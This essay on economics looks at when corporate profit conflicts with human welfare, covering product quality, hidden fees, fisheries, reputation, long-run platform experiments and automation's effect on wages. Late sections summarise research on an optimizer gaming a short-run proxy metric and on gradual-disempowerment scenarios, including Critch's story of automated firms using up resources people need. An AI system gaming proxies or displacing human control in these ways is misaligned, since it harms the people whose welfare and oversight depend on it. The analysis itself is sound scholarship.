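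Now suppose the better battery is worth nothing to Ann and 3 to Ben. The firm adds it, charges both of them 9 and earns 14. Ann pays 3 more for a battery that is worth nothing to her, and adding it costs the firm 4 but is worth only 3 to the two customers combined. A monopoly can therefore set quality too high as well as too low.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2022) give the general rule that a monopolist improves quality until the cost of a little more equals its benefit to the *marginal* customer, the one who is only just willing to buy. A planner maximizing total value would use the average benefit to all buyers. Profit therefore competes with quality that matters mainly to customers the firm is in no danger of losing.

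In *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (2003), Sibly gives the example of high water pressure, which households may value in case of fire. It doesn't lead them to use more water, so the water company gains no revenue from providing it. A monopolist that sells several versions of a product has another reason to limit quality, because making the cheaper versions worse discourages buyers who would pay more from choosing them. Mussa and Rosen, in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, found that such a firm almost always sells lower quality than competing firms would.

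Competition does not always correct quality, though. *Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2022) extends Spence's analysis to several rival firms. If all customers value an improvement equally, and a price cut draws a larger share of its new buyers from rivals than a quality improvement does, the firms compete harder on price and provide too little quality for the amount they sell. A monopolist with the same customers would get quality right.

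Hidden quality is a more serious problem. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars, whose owners know more about them than buyers do. Suppose three cars are worth $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 to their owners and 20 percent more to buyers, who can't tell them apart. Buyers will offer at most $2,400, the average value to them. The owner of the best car refuses, which lowers the average, so buyers now offer at most $1,800. The owner of the second car refuses too, and only the worst car is sold. In such a market, a manufacturer who spends more on durability can't charge more for it, so durability competes with profit.

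The owner of the best car could pay a mechanic to certify it. The owner of the second-best would then do the same, and buyers would assume the worst about any car without a certificate. Economists call this the full disclosure principle, and notes from MIT treat it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. It holds only if proof is cheap and credible, and if buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller offers none.

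### Hidden fees and weak judgment

Many buyers don't draw that conclusion. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) cites a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners say they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although the ink costs ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. In a British survey, about half of bank customers had no idea what their bank charged for common services.

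The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition would solve this problem, because a firm with fair prices could win customers by telling them about its rivals' charges. Gabaix and Laibson use a hotel example to explain why it may not. A room costs $100 to supply, and guests who don't think about extras when they book spend $20 on extras such as parking and phone calls, which cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival could offer a room for $100 with free extras and warn people about the other hotel's charges. But a guest who heeds the warning does better to book the $80 room and avoid the extras, even if avoiding them causes $10 worth of inconvenience. The rival gains no customers by warning people, so it has no reason to do so.

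In this model, a hotel can hide its charges and collect $20 from each guest who overlooks them, or openly charge every guest $10, which is low enough that nobody bothers to avoid it. Hiding the charges earns more only if more than half of guests overlook them. If 80 percent do, competition sets the room price at $84. Inattentive guests pay $104 in total, while careful ones pay $84 and put up with the inconvenience of avoiding the charges. Hotels make no more profit than they would if they all priced honestly, but none can afford to do so. Customers' understanding of what they will pay therefore competes with profit, even though competition between hotels has driven profit to zero.

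Customers do learn to avoid extra charges. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that people pay fewer extra bank fees the longer they have been customers. But new customers keep arriving, and firms keep inventing new charges.

Information helps the hotel guest but may not help someone who knows the odds and plays a slot machine anyway. In their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*, George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that free markets exploit weaknesses of judgment as readily as they meet real needs, because if one firm passes up such a profit, another will take it. In the slot machine case, customers' self-control competes with profit, even though all three conditions of the theorem can hold. Under the theorem, people count as better off when they get what they choose, so a purchase that the buyer later regrets still counts as a gain.

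### How general the failures are

These cases are common. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. In practice, every economy meets at least one of these conditions.

When one person's demand pushes up a price, other buyers lose what sellers gain, and in the ideal model these effects cancel out. Greenwald and Stiglitz argue that they no longer cancel if the price also changes something that nobody pays for. In the used-car market, a higher price brings in better cars and so raises average quality for every buyer, a benefit that the seller of a good car doesn't take into account. They prove that when buyers know only the average quality, any small tax or subsidy that raises it is worthwhile.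 In their simplest example, insured drivers don't bear the full cost of their accidents, so a small tax on alcohol prevents more harm than it causes.

Greenwald and Stiglitz consider taxes that improve on the market even when information stays as poor as it was. They therefore reject an older defense of markets, which held that markets are efficient once we allow for the cost of information. They conclude that the theorem identifies "the singular set of circumstances under which the economy is Pareto efficient."

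Greenwald and Stiglitz show that improvements exist, but not how large they are. They think that many small failures may add up to a large one, but they don't estimate the total. They also set politics aside in a footnote, so we can't infer that a real government would choose the right tax. Profit and welfare could still be complementary in most of what firms do, even if no market is perfectly efficient.

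Law, competition and reputation repair many failures, but each repairs only some. Competition brings the monopolist's price down from 6 to 2, but it increases the dumping and leaves the hotel's charges hidden. A law that charges 3 for each unit's waste stops the dumping, but the monopolist would spend up to 9 on lobbying to block it. Regulating quality is harder because, as Spence points out, the regulator would have to know what quality is worth to the average customer.

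Akerlof's paper has a section on institutions that counteract the effects of hidden quality, such as guarantees and brand names. Reputation can also protect quality over time, but Rasmusen explains, in discussing a model by Klein and Leffler, that the price must stay above the cost of production so that a seller who cheats loses profitable sales later. Customers therefore pay extra for reliable quality. Reputation among customers also does little for people downstream, who aren't customers.

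### Separating profit from ethics

When a harm remains profitable, a company's owners could still decide to give up the profit. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and leave good causes to individuals. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, reply that Friedman is right only when making money and doing good are separable.

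Charity is separable from making a profit, because shareholders can donate their dividends as well as the company can donate its profits. Selling the high-capacity gun magazines used in mass shootings is not separable, because although shareholders who worry about shootings could spend their dividends on gun control, it would probably be more effective for the store not to sell the magazines. If anyone can undo a harm for less than the profit it brings, a company can maximize profit first and others can repair the damage. Otherwise, someone has to consider the harm when the company decides what to do.

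In Hart and Zingales's numerical example, a company can earn $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. The clean choice is better overall, by $100 to $90. A shareholder who weights profit at 1 and harm to others at λ prefers the clean choice if 100 > 150 − 60λ, which means λ > 5/6. Shareholders who count a dollar of harm to others as 80 cents of their own money would still choose to pollute.

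A company may not stay clean even if its shareholders want it to. Suppose it earns $100 with a clean method and would earn $150 with a dirty one. A bidder who cares only about money can offer $120 for it, switch to the dirty method and make $30. Each small shareholder has almost no influence on whether the bid succeeds, and may get a lower price by holding out, so even those who would vote against pollution sell. A bidder who wanted to clean up a dirty company would lose $50, because they would have to pay $150 for a business that would then earn $100. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift."

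Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law now makes this kind of takeover difficult. But the drift may continue if directors believe they have a legal duty to maximize financial returns. Martin Shkreli, then head of the drug company Turing, cited such a duty after raising the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales think Shkreli could lawfully have refused to raise the price.

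Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. A vote matters only if it is decisive, so a shareholder can assume that it will be, and has to weigh the harm. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales report that shareholders have become dramatically more engaged on environmental and social issues, sometimes supporting actions that may reduce a company's market value. People downstream who own no shares still have no vote, so their protection depends on how much the shareholders care about them.

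Competition can make owners more willing to give up the profit from a polluting method, because it shrinks that profit. Suppose a company can make 100 units for $1 each by a dirty method or $2 each by a clean one. At any price above $2, switching to the clean method costs the owners $100. If competition lowers the price to $1.20, the dirty method earns only $20, so the owners give up much less by abandoning it. But the clean method would lose money at that price, so they would have to close the company to stop polluting. If a rival using the dirty method then took over its customers, the owners would have given up their profit without reducing pollution.

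## What a long time horizon changes

A restaurant that switches to cheaper fish may earn more this month but lose customers over the next year as they notice the change. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much the owner cares about next year's profit. Customers' trust, workers' health and fish populations are all *stocks*, which last from one year to the next, can recover if left alone, and can be depleted for money now. Even an owner who wants only profit has a reason to preserve a stock that will yield profit later. Economists studying fisheries worked out how strong that reason is.

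### How many fish a patient owner leaves

Suppose one company owns a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. It can catch any amount at no cost and sell each ton for $1. The company's *discount rate*, δ, is the yearly return it could earn by investing its money elsewhere, so an income of $1 a year forever is worth 1/δ dollars today. If the company immediately catches all but *S* tons and from then on catches only each year's growth, *g*(*S*), its fish are worth

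(100 − *S*) + *g*(*S*)/δ.

Leaving one more ton in the lake costs $1 today and adds *g*′(*S*), the marginal growth, to every later catch. The company therefore leaves more fish until

*g*′(*S*) = δ.

At that point, the last ton left in the lake grows exactly as fast as money invested elsewhere.

Biologists often assume *logistic* growth, *g*(*S*) = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *K* is the largest population the lake can support and *r* is the growth rate when there are very few fish. (This *r* is unrelated to risk aversion.) Marginal growth is then *r*(1 − 2*S*/*K*), and with *K* = 100 the best stock is 50(1 − δ/*r*).

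Let *r* be 0.1. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the company keeps 25 tons, which makes its fish worth $112.50. It would get only $100 by catching everything at once or by keeping 50 tons, the stock that gives the largest yearly catch. At a discount rate of 10 percent or more, the best stock is zero, because the fish population never grows faster than money invested at that rate.

Even an owner with almost no preference for early profit keeps only 50 tons in the lake, half of what it would naturally hold. Beyond that point, the owner's patience doesn't help someone who values a full lake for its own sake, just as the workers' usefulness to the factory didn't improve their health beyond the level that maximized profit.

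### When extinction pays

*Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) described a case in which a single owner profits most by wiping out a species. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition between fishers. In a companion article in *Science*, which the University of Washington (2007) quotes, Clark wrote that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". Blue whales were a natural example because their population grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere.

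Clark attached further conditions to this result, as Sinn (1982) points out. One is that the last few fish must be worth catching. If each ton costs *c*(*S*) to catch and sells at a price *p*, the rule becomes

*g*′(*S*) − *c*′(*S*)*g*(*S*)/(*p* − *c*(*S*)) = δ.

Fish are usually cheaper to catch when there are more of them, so *c*′ is negative and the new term adds to the return on leaving fish in the lake. This term is the yearly saving from having one more ton of fish to search among, divided by the profit from catching that ton now. If a ton costs 20/*S* dollars to catch, fishing stops being profitable once only 20 tons are left.

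| Discount rate | Best stock if catching is free | Best stock if scarce fish cost more to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 2% | 40 | 54 |
| 5% | 25 | 46 |
| 8% | 10 | 40 |
| 10% | 0 | 37 |
| 20% | 0 | 29 |

With these costs, no discount rate makes it worth catching the last 20 tons. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, applied this reasoning to four real fisheries, including one for the slow-growing orange roughy. In all four, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. According to the University of Washington, where Hilborn works, boats needed 20 to 30 percent less effort to catch about the same amount once the stock reached that level.

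The university's summary goes further and suggests that fishing a stock to extinction would never be profitable, but that does not hold for every resource. The last tree in a forest costs about as much to cut as the first, so harvest costs protect trees much less than they protect fish.

Even an owner with a long time horizon may fish a species to extinction. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) considers species that die out once their numbers fall below some minimum. Suppose that minimum is 25 tons in the lake, and fishing is profitable down to 20. A population just above 25 tons recovers so slowly that the owner may earn more by catching the rest now, even at a low discount rate. Cropper concludes that a profit-maximizing owner is a danger to a species that uncontrolled fishing has nearly destroyed. A company that buys a brand with hardly any trust left may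 be in a similar position, because rebuilding the trust would take years, while it can overcharge the remaining customers immediately.

### Trust as an asset

Suppose an alarm costs $8 to make well and $5 to make badly, and customers need a year to find out which kind they bought. A maker who cheats saves $3 per alarm for a year and then has no customers. An honest maker continues to earn a premium, the price *p* minus the cost of $8. Honesty pays if the lost future premiums are worth at least as much as the one-time gain:

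(*p* − 8)/δ ≥ 3.

Under the condition in Klein and Leffler's 1981 model of reputation, the price has to be at least $8.15 at a discount rate of 5 percent, so buyers have some reason to distrust a lower price.

Carl Shapiro's 1983 model explains why new makers don't enter the market and compete the premium away. Customers don't trust a new maker, so it has to sell good alarms for $5, the price of bad ones, until they learn that its alarms are good. This costs the maker $3 per alarm in the first year, and the later premium of 15 cents a year is a 5 percent return on that investment. Like the fish in the lake, a reputation is worth keeping only as long as it earns the discount rate. If the rate rises to 10 percent, a maker who charges $8.15 does better by cheating.

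Slow discovery has a similar effect to impatience. If customers need five years to recognize a bad alarm, the premium has to be at least 83 cents, because a maker that cheats can save $3 on every alarm for five years before losing anything. If customers never trace the fault to its maker, no premium is high enough to deter cheating.

### What longer experiments found

Online companies can test how quickly customers react by giving randomly chosen users a different version of a service. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 13 organizations in which most of these tests lasted two weeks or less.

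*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent, because users had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more ads, which now looked better than the results. Bing's executives used its share of all queries and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so judging the test by these measures would have favored the bug.

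Kohavi and colleagues broke down monthly queries into the number of users, the visits per user and the queries per visit. They concluded that Bing should try to increase visits per user, since satisfied people come back, and that fewer queries per visit would usually be a good sign as long as people found their answer. They inferred the bug's long-run harm rather than measuring it. But Sigerson and colleagues describe a later test in which Bing deliberately made its results worse, and users gradually came back less often.

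Google's researchers wanted to know whether bad ads teach people to ignore ads. This is hard to measure because the immediate effect of showing more ads is much larger than the slow change in people's habits. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) therefore showed both test groups the same ads afterwards, so any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned during the test. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people's willingness to click depended on how relevant the earlier ads had been and on the quality of the pages they led to. Google then halved the number of ads in its mobile search over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

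In three other cases, a change had one effect at first and the opposite later. One is a year-long test in which Meta sent fewer notifications. Its data scientists describe the test in a post that *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reproduces in part. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the other two.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
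|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only a few, relevant notifications | People use Facebook less | After a year, they use it more |
| Facebook stops penalizing some low-quality posts, such as clickbait | After a month, activity is slightly higher | After two years, it is lower |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, it is up |

A company can also design its software to account for delayed effects. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a program that decides whether to send each notification by estimating how it will affect the user's later behavior. The best version sent fewer notifications than the existing system, and more people used the app each day.

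### How common such reversals are

Published reversals make reversals seem more common than they are, because companies and researchers like to write about surprises. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and most of them thought short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues also cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

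Two months may be too short to see a reversal, since Facebook's notification test took about a year to show a gain. Companies also tend to stop tests that start badly, so they seldom learn whether an early loss would have turned into a gain. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The experts did agree that reversals are more likely in some cases, including changes to content quality and games that push players too hard to spend money. In these cases, a company uses up its customers' goodwill. A typical test of a new button does not affect goodwill much, so the low overall rate of reversals is weak evidence about the cases that matter most here.

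Over a longer horizon, a harmful choice can also look more costly and still be profitable. Pandora, an American internet radio service, varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners and kept each person's level fixed for 21 months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 percent at first and by 0.07 percent at the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a test of a month or two would have measured only a third of it.

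But even the full effect is small. The average listener heard 3.6 ads an hour. Adding one more ad an hour, a 28 percent increase, reduced listening by 2.1 percent, so the total number of ads heard would still rise by about a quarter. Pandora's advertising revenue would rise by the same proportion if the price per ad stayed the same. More ads also led more people to pay for the version without ads. Listeners' enjoyment therefore seems to compete with Pandora's profit even over the long run, at least within the range of ad levels tested. The true effect on listening may be somewhat larger, because the experiment changed the ads only in Pandora's mobile app.

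Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) ran a second experiment on more than seven million Pandora users. Subscriptions took less than six months to respond fully to the number of ads, but listening took more than a year. A manager who checked the results after six months would see all the extra subscriptions but only part of the lost listening.

Averaging over only the users who remain can also hide a loss. Suppose 100 people each use a service for ten hours a week, and a change drives away ten of them. The remaining users still average ten hours. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026) warn that a change can look good in the short run and neutral in the long run, yet still lose value because users left. They propose estimating the lost future value of those users separately.

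None of these experiments shows that people who keep using a service are better off. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to content ranking seldom affect users' satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. They also found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps people coming back more than showing the newest posts first. A platform that optimizes only for long-run use would therefore rank largely by engagement and give some weight to quality.

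### Workers who leave

An employer shares in the benefits of a worker's future health only while the worker stays. Suppose a course of physiotherapy costs $1,000 and would let a worker with a bad back produce $200 more each year. With a discount rate of 5 percent and a worker who never leaves, the extra output is worth $4,000 to the employer. If workers leave at a yearly rate *q*, it is worth

200/(δ + *q*).

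Turnover acts exactly like a higher discount rate. The treatment stops being profitable for the employer once turnover passes 15 percent. When turnover (*q*) is 45 percent, the extra output is worth only $400 to the employer, who therefore will not pay for the treatment. A worker who leaves still has a healthier back, which may be just as useful in the next job, but the first employer does not share in that benefit.

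Employers protect workers least from harms that build up slowly. Suppose the current pace of work will injure a worker in five years, and the injury will cost the employer $10,000 if the worker is still there. Without turnover, preventing the injury is worth about $7,800 to the employer today. With turnover at 45 percent, it is worth about $800, because nine out of ten workers will have left by then. An employer can therefore have good reason to protect health that affects this year's output and still ignore the strain injuries of the next decade.

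Turnover is partly the employer's choice. Better conditions make workers more likely to stay, and investing in their health is more worthwhile when they do, so keeping workers and keeping them healthy are complementary. Two employers with the same technology could settle on very different policies, one keeping healthy staff for years and the other continually wearing out new recruits. Which policy is more profitable depends largely on how much it costs to find and train a replacement.

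We should then expect employers to take better care of workers who tend to stay, but a simple comparison between firms could not confirm this. People may stay in a job for decades because they are healthy, or because a strong union protects both their jobs and their health.

### Stocks that nobody owns

Rivals can take away the benefits of patience. If other boats catch 20 percent of the fish that a company leaves each year, then at a discount rate of 5 percent, a fish has to grow by 25 percent a year to be worth leaving. No fish in the example lake grows that fast, so when anyone can fish there, the company takes everything it can. Hilborn told the University of Washington that managing fisheries for profit works only where individuals or groups have secure rights to a share of the catch. Without such rights, each fisher gains by buying a bigger boat.

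Such rights are harder to enforce in some places than in others. *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) sorts countries by their ability to protect a shared resource as world prices change. In its theory, that ability depends partly on how fast the resource grows and how patient people are, which also determine how much of the resource a single owner would keep.

Users' attention can be a shared stock too. In Facebook's early years, outside developers could send notifications to people who had installed their apps. A developer who sent too many got all the extra clicks, but annoyed users became less likely to open anyone's notifications. Claussen, Kretschmer and Mayrhofer, in *Incentives for Quality over Time*, describe how many low-quality apps made Facebook worse for its users. In February 2008, Facebook began to limit each app's notifications according to how often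 people clicked on them. Facebook had reason to do this because it lost out whenever people tired of the site, whichever app had caused it.

### An optimizer with a deadline

A patient owner may still hire an impatient agent. If the lake's manager earns a bonus for this quarter's catch and nothing afterward, they have no reason to leave any fish in the lake on the last day of the quarter. The Washington Post's chief revenue officer told Digiday that when publishers have quarterly numbers to meet, "it's hard to take the long view."

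The same problem arises in *reinforcement learning*, which trains an AI system by rewarding its actions. Designers often multiply future rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. Even with a factor of 0.99, if each step is a day, a dollar of profit a year from now counts for less than three cents. A system trained this way would treat a reputation that pays off over several years as nearly worthless, even if the company that owns it is very patient.

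One remedy is to reward the agent for a short-run sign of long-run success. Companies already do this when they can't wait a year for a result, but Sigerson and colleagues describe how it can go wrong. Suppose past tests show that changes which bring more people back on day 7 also bring more back on day 60. A team could then raise the day-7 number by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without giving anyone a better reason to stay. The two numbers had risen together because earlier changes made the service more useful, and an optimizer that raises the first number in the easiest way can break that link. The experts at the workshop thought there was no substitute for running at least some long experiments.

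### Patience and lock-in

Patience raises the value of every investment that pays off later, not only keeping customers' trust. Suppose the alarm maker spends $3 a year per customer on good quality because customers would otherwise leave. For $40 per customer, it could instead design the alarms to work only with its own monitoring service, so customers would have to replace the whole system to switch to a rival. They would then stay even if quality fell.

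At a discount rate of 10 percent, paying for good quality forever costs $30 in today's money, so the maker keeps paying for it. At 5 percent, the rate of a more patient company, it costs $60, and the maker does better to abandon quality and lock customers in. A patient company may similarly do better to replace workers with machines than to pay to keep the workers healthy.

The reputation condition assumes that customers who feel cheated will leave. Rivals and rules that make switching easy help them do so, but a patient company also has more to gain from weakening both. Long-run measurement may not reveal the change, because a count of the customers who remain after a year includes trapped customers as well as satisfied ones.

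## What happens when output no longer needs people

A profit-seeking firm looks after its workers' health because healthy workers produce more, but this reason weakens as machines take over the work. In the earlier factory example, the profit-maximizing level of health was 6. Suppose machines do a share *a* of the work and workers' health affects only the rest. Each unit of health then adds 12(1 − *a*) to revenue instead of 12, and the profit-maximizing level falls to 6(1 − *a*).

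| Share of work done by machines | Health the owner chooses | Best level, counting its worth to workers | Owner's choice as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 23% |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The best level of health falls too, because health has fewer uses, but it never drops below 2, since the workers still value health for its own sake. Once machines do everything, health brings in no revenue and still costs money. It then competes with profit at every level, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume, and the owner, who wanted only profit from the start, cuts it to the minimum.

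The average is the same whether the owner dismisses people or gives each of them less to do. If machines replace half the workers and the other half do their old jobs, the owner keeps the remaining workers at 6 and spends nothing on those dismissed.

Machines can also make the remaining work more valuable. For example, if a technician who looks after ten machines falls ill, all ten may stop. If each unit of remaining human work becomes *m* times as valuable, the owner chooses a health level of 6*m*(1 − *a*). With half the work automated and the rest worth twice as much, health stays at 6. With nine-tenths automated, the rest has to be worth ten times as much to keep health at that level. Automation can therefore, for a long time, give employers more reason to look after workers, until machines take over the last of the work.

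Employers may also invest less in workers before machines can replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of incremental AI progress, calls this *anticipatory disinvestment*. The chance that a machine will take over a job lowers the value of a worker's future health to the employer, just as turnover does. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the physiotherapy in the earlier example stops being profitable once that chance passes 15 percent a year.

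### Wages and the labor share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. People or computers can do each kind of work, so the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is labor, *Q* is computation, and α is the computation needed to replace one unit of human work.

Suppose output requires two tasks and equals √(*X*₁*X*₂). Replacing a unit of human work takes one unit of computation in task 1 and four in task 2. The economy has one worker and *Q* units of computation. As long as only people can do task 2, computers do task 1 and output is √*Q*. The worker's wage equals the marginal product of labor, which is √*Q*/2.

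Once computers can also do task 2, a worker in that task saves four units of computation, so the economy has the equivalent of *Q* + 4 units. Output is highest when half of them go to each task, which gives (*Q* + 4)/4. An extra worker adds 4/4 = 1, so the wage is 1 however large *Q* becomes.

| Computation *Q* | Output if only people can do task 2 | Wage | Labor share | Output if computers can do both | Wage | Labor share |
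|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 26 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 2,501 | 1 | 0.04% |

The labor share falls toward zero, but the wage does not. Without computers, the worker would divide the day between the tasks and earn 0.5, so full automation doubles the original wage. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before automation, provided that labor and computation are the only scarce inputs. If wages did fall below that level, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

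But a worker who earned 5 while computers could do only task 1 loses four-fifths of that when computers learn task 2. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian make this objection in general terms in their published comment, *Discussion* (2025). Today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with an economy that has no automation does not show that workers will gain from the automation still to come. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

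How abruptly wages change depends on which obstacle is removed last. If the method for automating task 2 already exists and computation is scarce, the wage rises to 1 and levels off. If computation is abundant and the method is developed late, the wage drops suddenly.

The wage and the labor share matter for different reasons. Curing an illness that reduces a worker's capacity by a tenth is worth a tenth of the wage, so if the wage stays at 1, employers continue to have a reason to pay for some treatment. The labor share indicates how much the economy depends on workers as a group. In the last row, if half of all workers stopped working, output would fall by 29 percent if only people could do task 2, and by 0.02 percent if computers could do both tasks. Restrepo's title refers to this second case.

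Wages themselves can approach zero only if some other input is scarce. Suppose machines do exactly what workers do, and both need land, which is fixed in supply. If output is √(*Q* + 1) with one worker and *Q* machines, raising *Q* from 0 to 99 increases output from 1 to 10 but cuts the wage from 0.5 to 0.05. At some point the wage no longer buys enough food. Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. In this example the sum rises from 1 to 5.05, but a worker who owns no land receives only the wage.

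The labor share stays high only while people are needed for something essential. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, the share of income going to the scarce human task even rises toward 100 percent, just as the value of a shrinking environment came to dominate the value of everything else.

### Dependence as a protection

Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by doing the work. Labor receives about 60 percent of US GDP, and states need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Even harmful ideologies have had limits, because a movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. The influence people have because they are needed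 is easy to overlook, since nobody has seen a society without it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection without disobeying anyone. Workers whom AI replaces lose income, and therefore influence as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies gains less from an educated public, and automated police do not refuse orders. These losses reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying. The paper distinguishes *relative disempowerment*, where people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, where they cannot meet basic needs. The two-task economy leads to the first, and the economy with fixed land leads to the second.

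Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. States and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power. Software companies, for example, have offered free meals and laundry to engineers who were hard to replace. Drago and Laine also answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may, but a state that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

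They add that governments will put money into AI instead of people because AI earns more. That does not follow if a government can borrow, since it would gain by funding both as long as both pay for themselves. On purely financial grounds, it would choose AI over schools only if schools returned less than they cost, or if it could not raise enough money for everything worthwhile.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes how companies might come to need neither workers nor human customers. In its scenario, companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People enjoy very cheap goods for a while, which makes it hard to prove in court that the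 companies are doing harm. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not. Critch tells several versions of the story, some replacing managers first and others engineers, to show that competition to produce more leads to the same outcome. He calls this process "industrial dehumanization" in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024).

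All these arguments probably overstate how much people's welfare has depended on their usefulness. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Pensioners vote, and many younger people care about them. But the state still needs other people's work, and those workers expect pensions of their own, so its treatment of pensioners does not show what would happen if it needed nobody's work.

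### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine look for evidence in *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Oil revenue depends little on whether most citizens can read, so the government has little financial reason to teach them. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the resource curse.

The record is mixed, however. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats share the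 wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and a large rise would be a sign that the curse was starting. But by their own figures, oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. Norway has saved over $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. So the share of revenue that comes from a resource is, by itself, a poor guide to how a government treats its people.

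Norway was a stable democracy with a competent civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. If the pattern carries over to AI, established democracies have a better chance of staying democratic than the name "curse" suggests, but Drago and Laine argue that few countries are as well governed as Norway.

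They also see two ways AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. An oil state also still needs human soldiers and police, whereas automated forces could put down the kind of revolt that Eibl and Hertog think made rulers generous. The second difference is more serious because it removes the only protection that seems to have worked in autocracies.

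An older example supports this. According to *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper that Drago and Laine discuss, scarce bronze weapons gave power to small warrior elites, while cheaper iron let rulers arm large parts of the population, and economic inequality fell. A few striking cases can't establish a general law, but they suggest that being needed in war, and not only at work, has protected people.

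### What could replace that protection

Economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment with comparative advantage, the idea that people can still gain by doing the work in which they are least far behind, even if computers are better at everything. Restrepo accepts that this keeps wages above zero as long as computation is scarce. But it leaves no essential task to people alone, because a fixed number of workers would hold back an economy whose computers keep multiplying. Comparative advantage therefore protects some income, and workers' health to the extent that employers find it worth maintaining at that wage, but not people's influence. Where land is scarce, it may not protect even their income.

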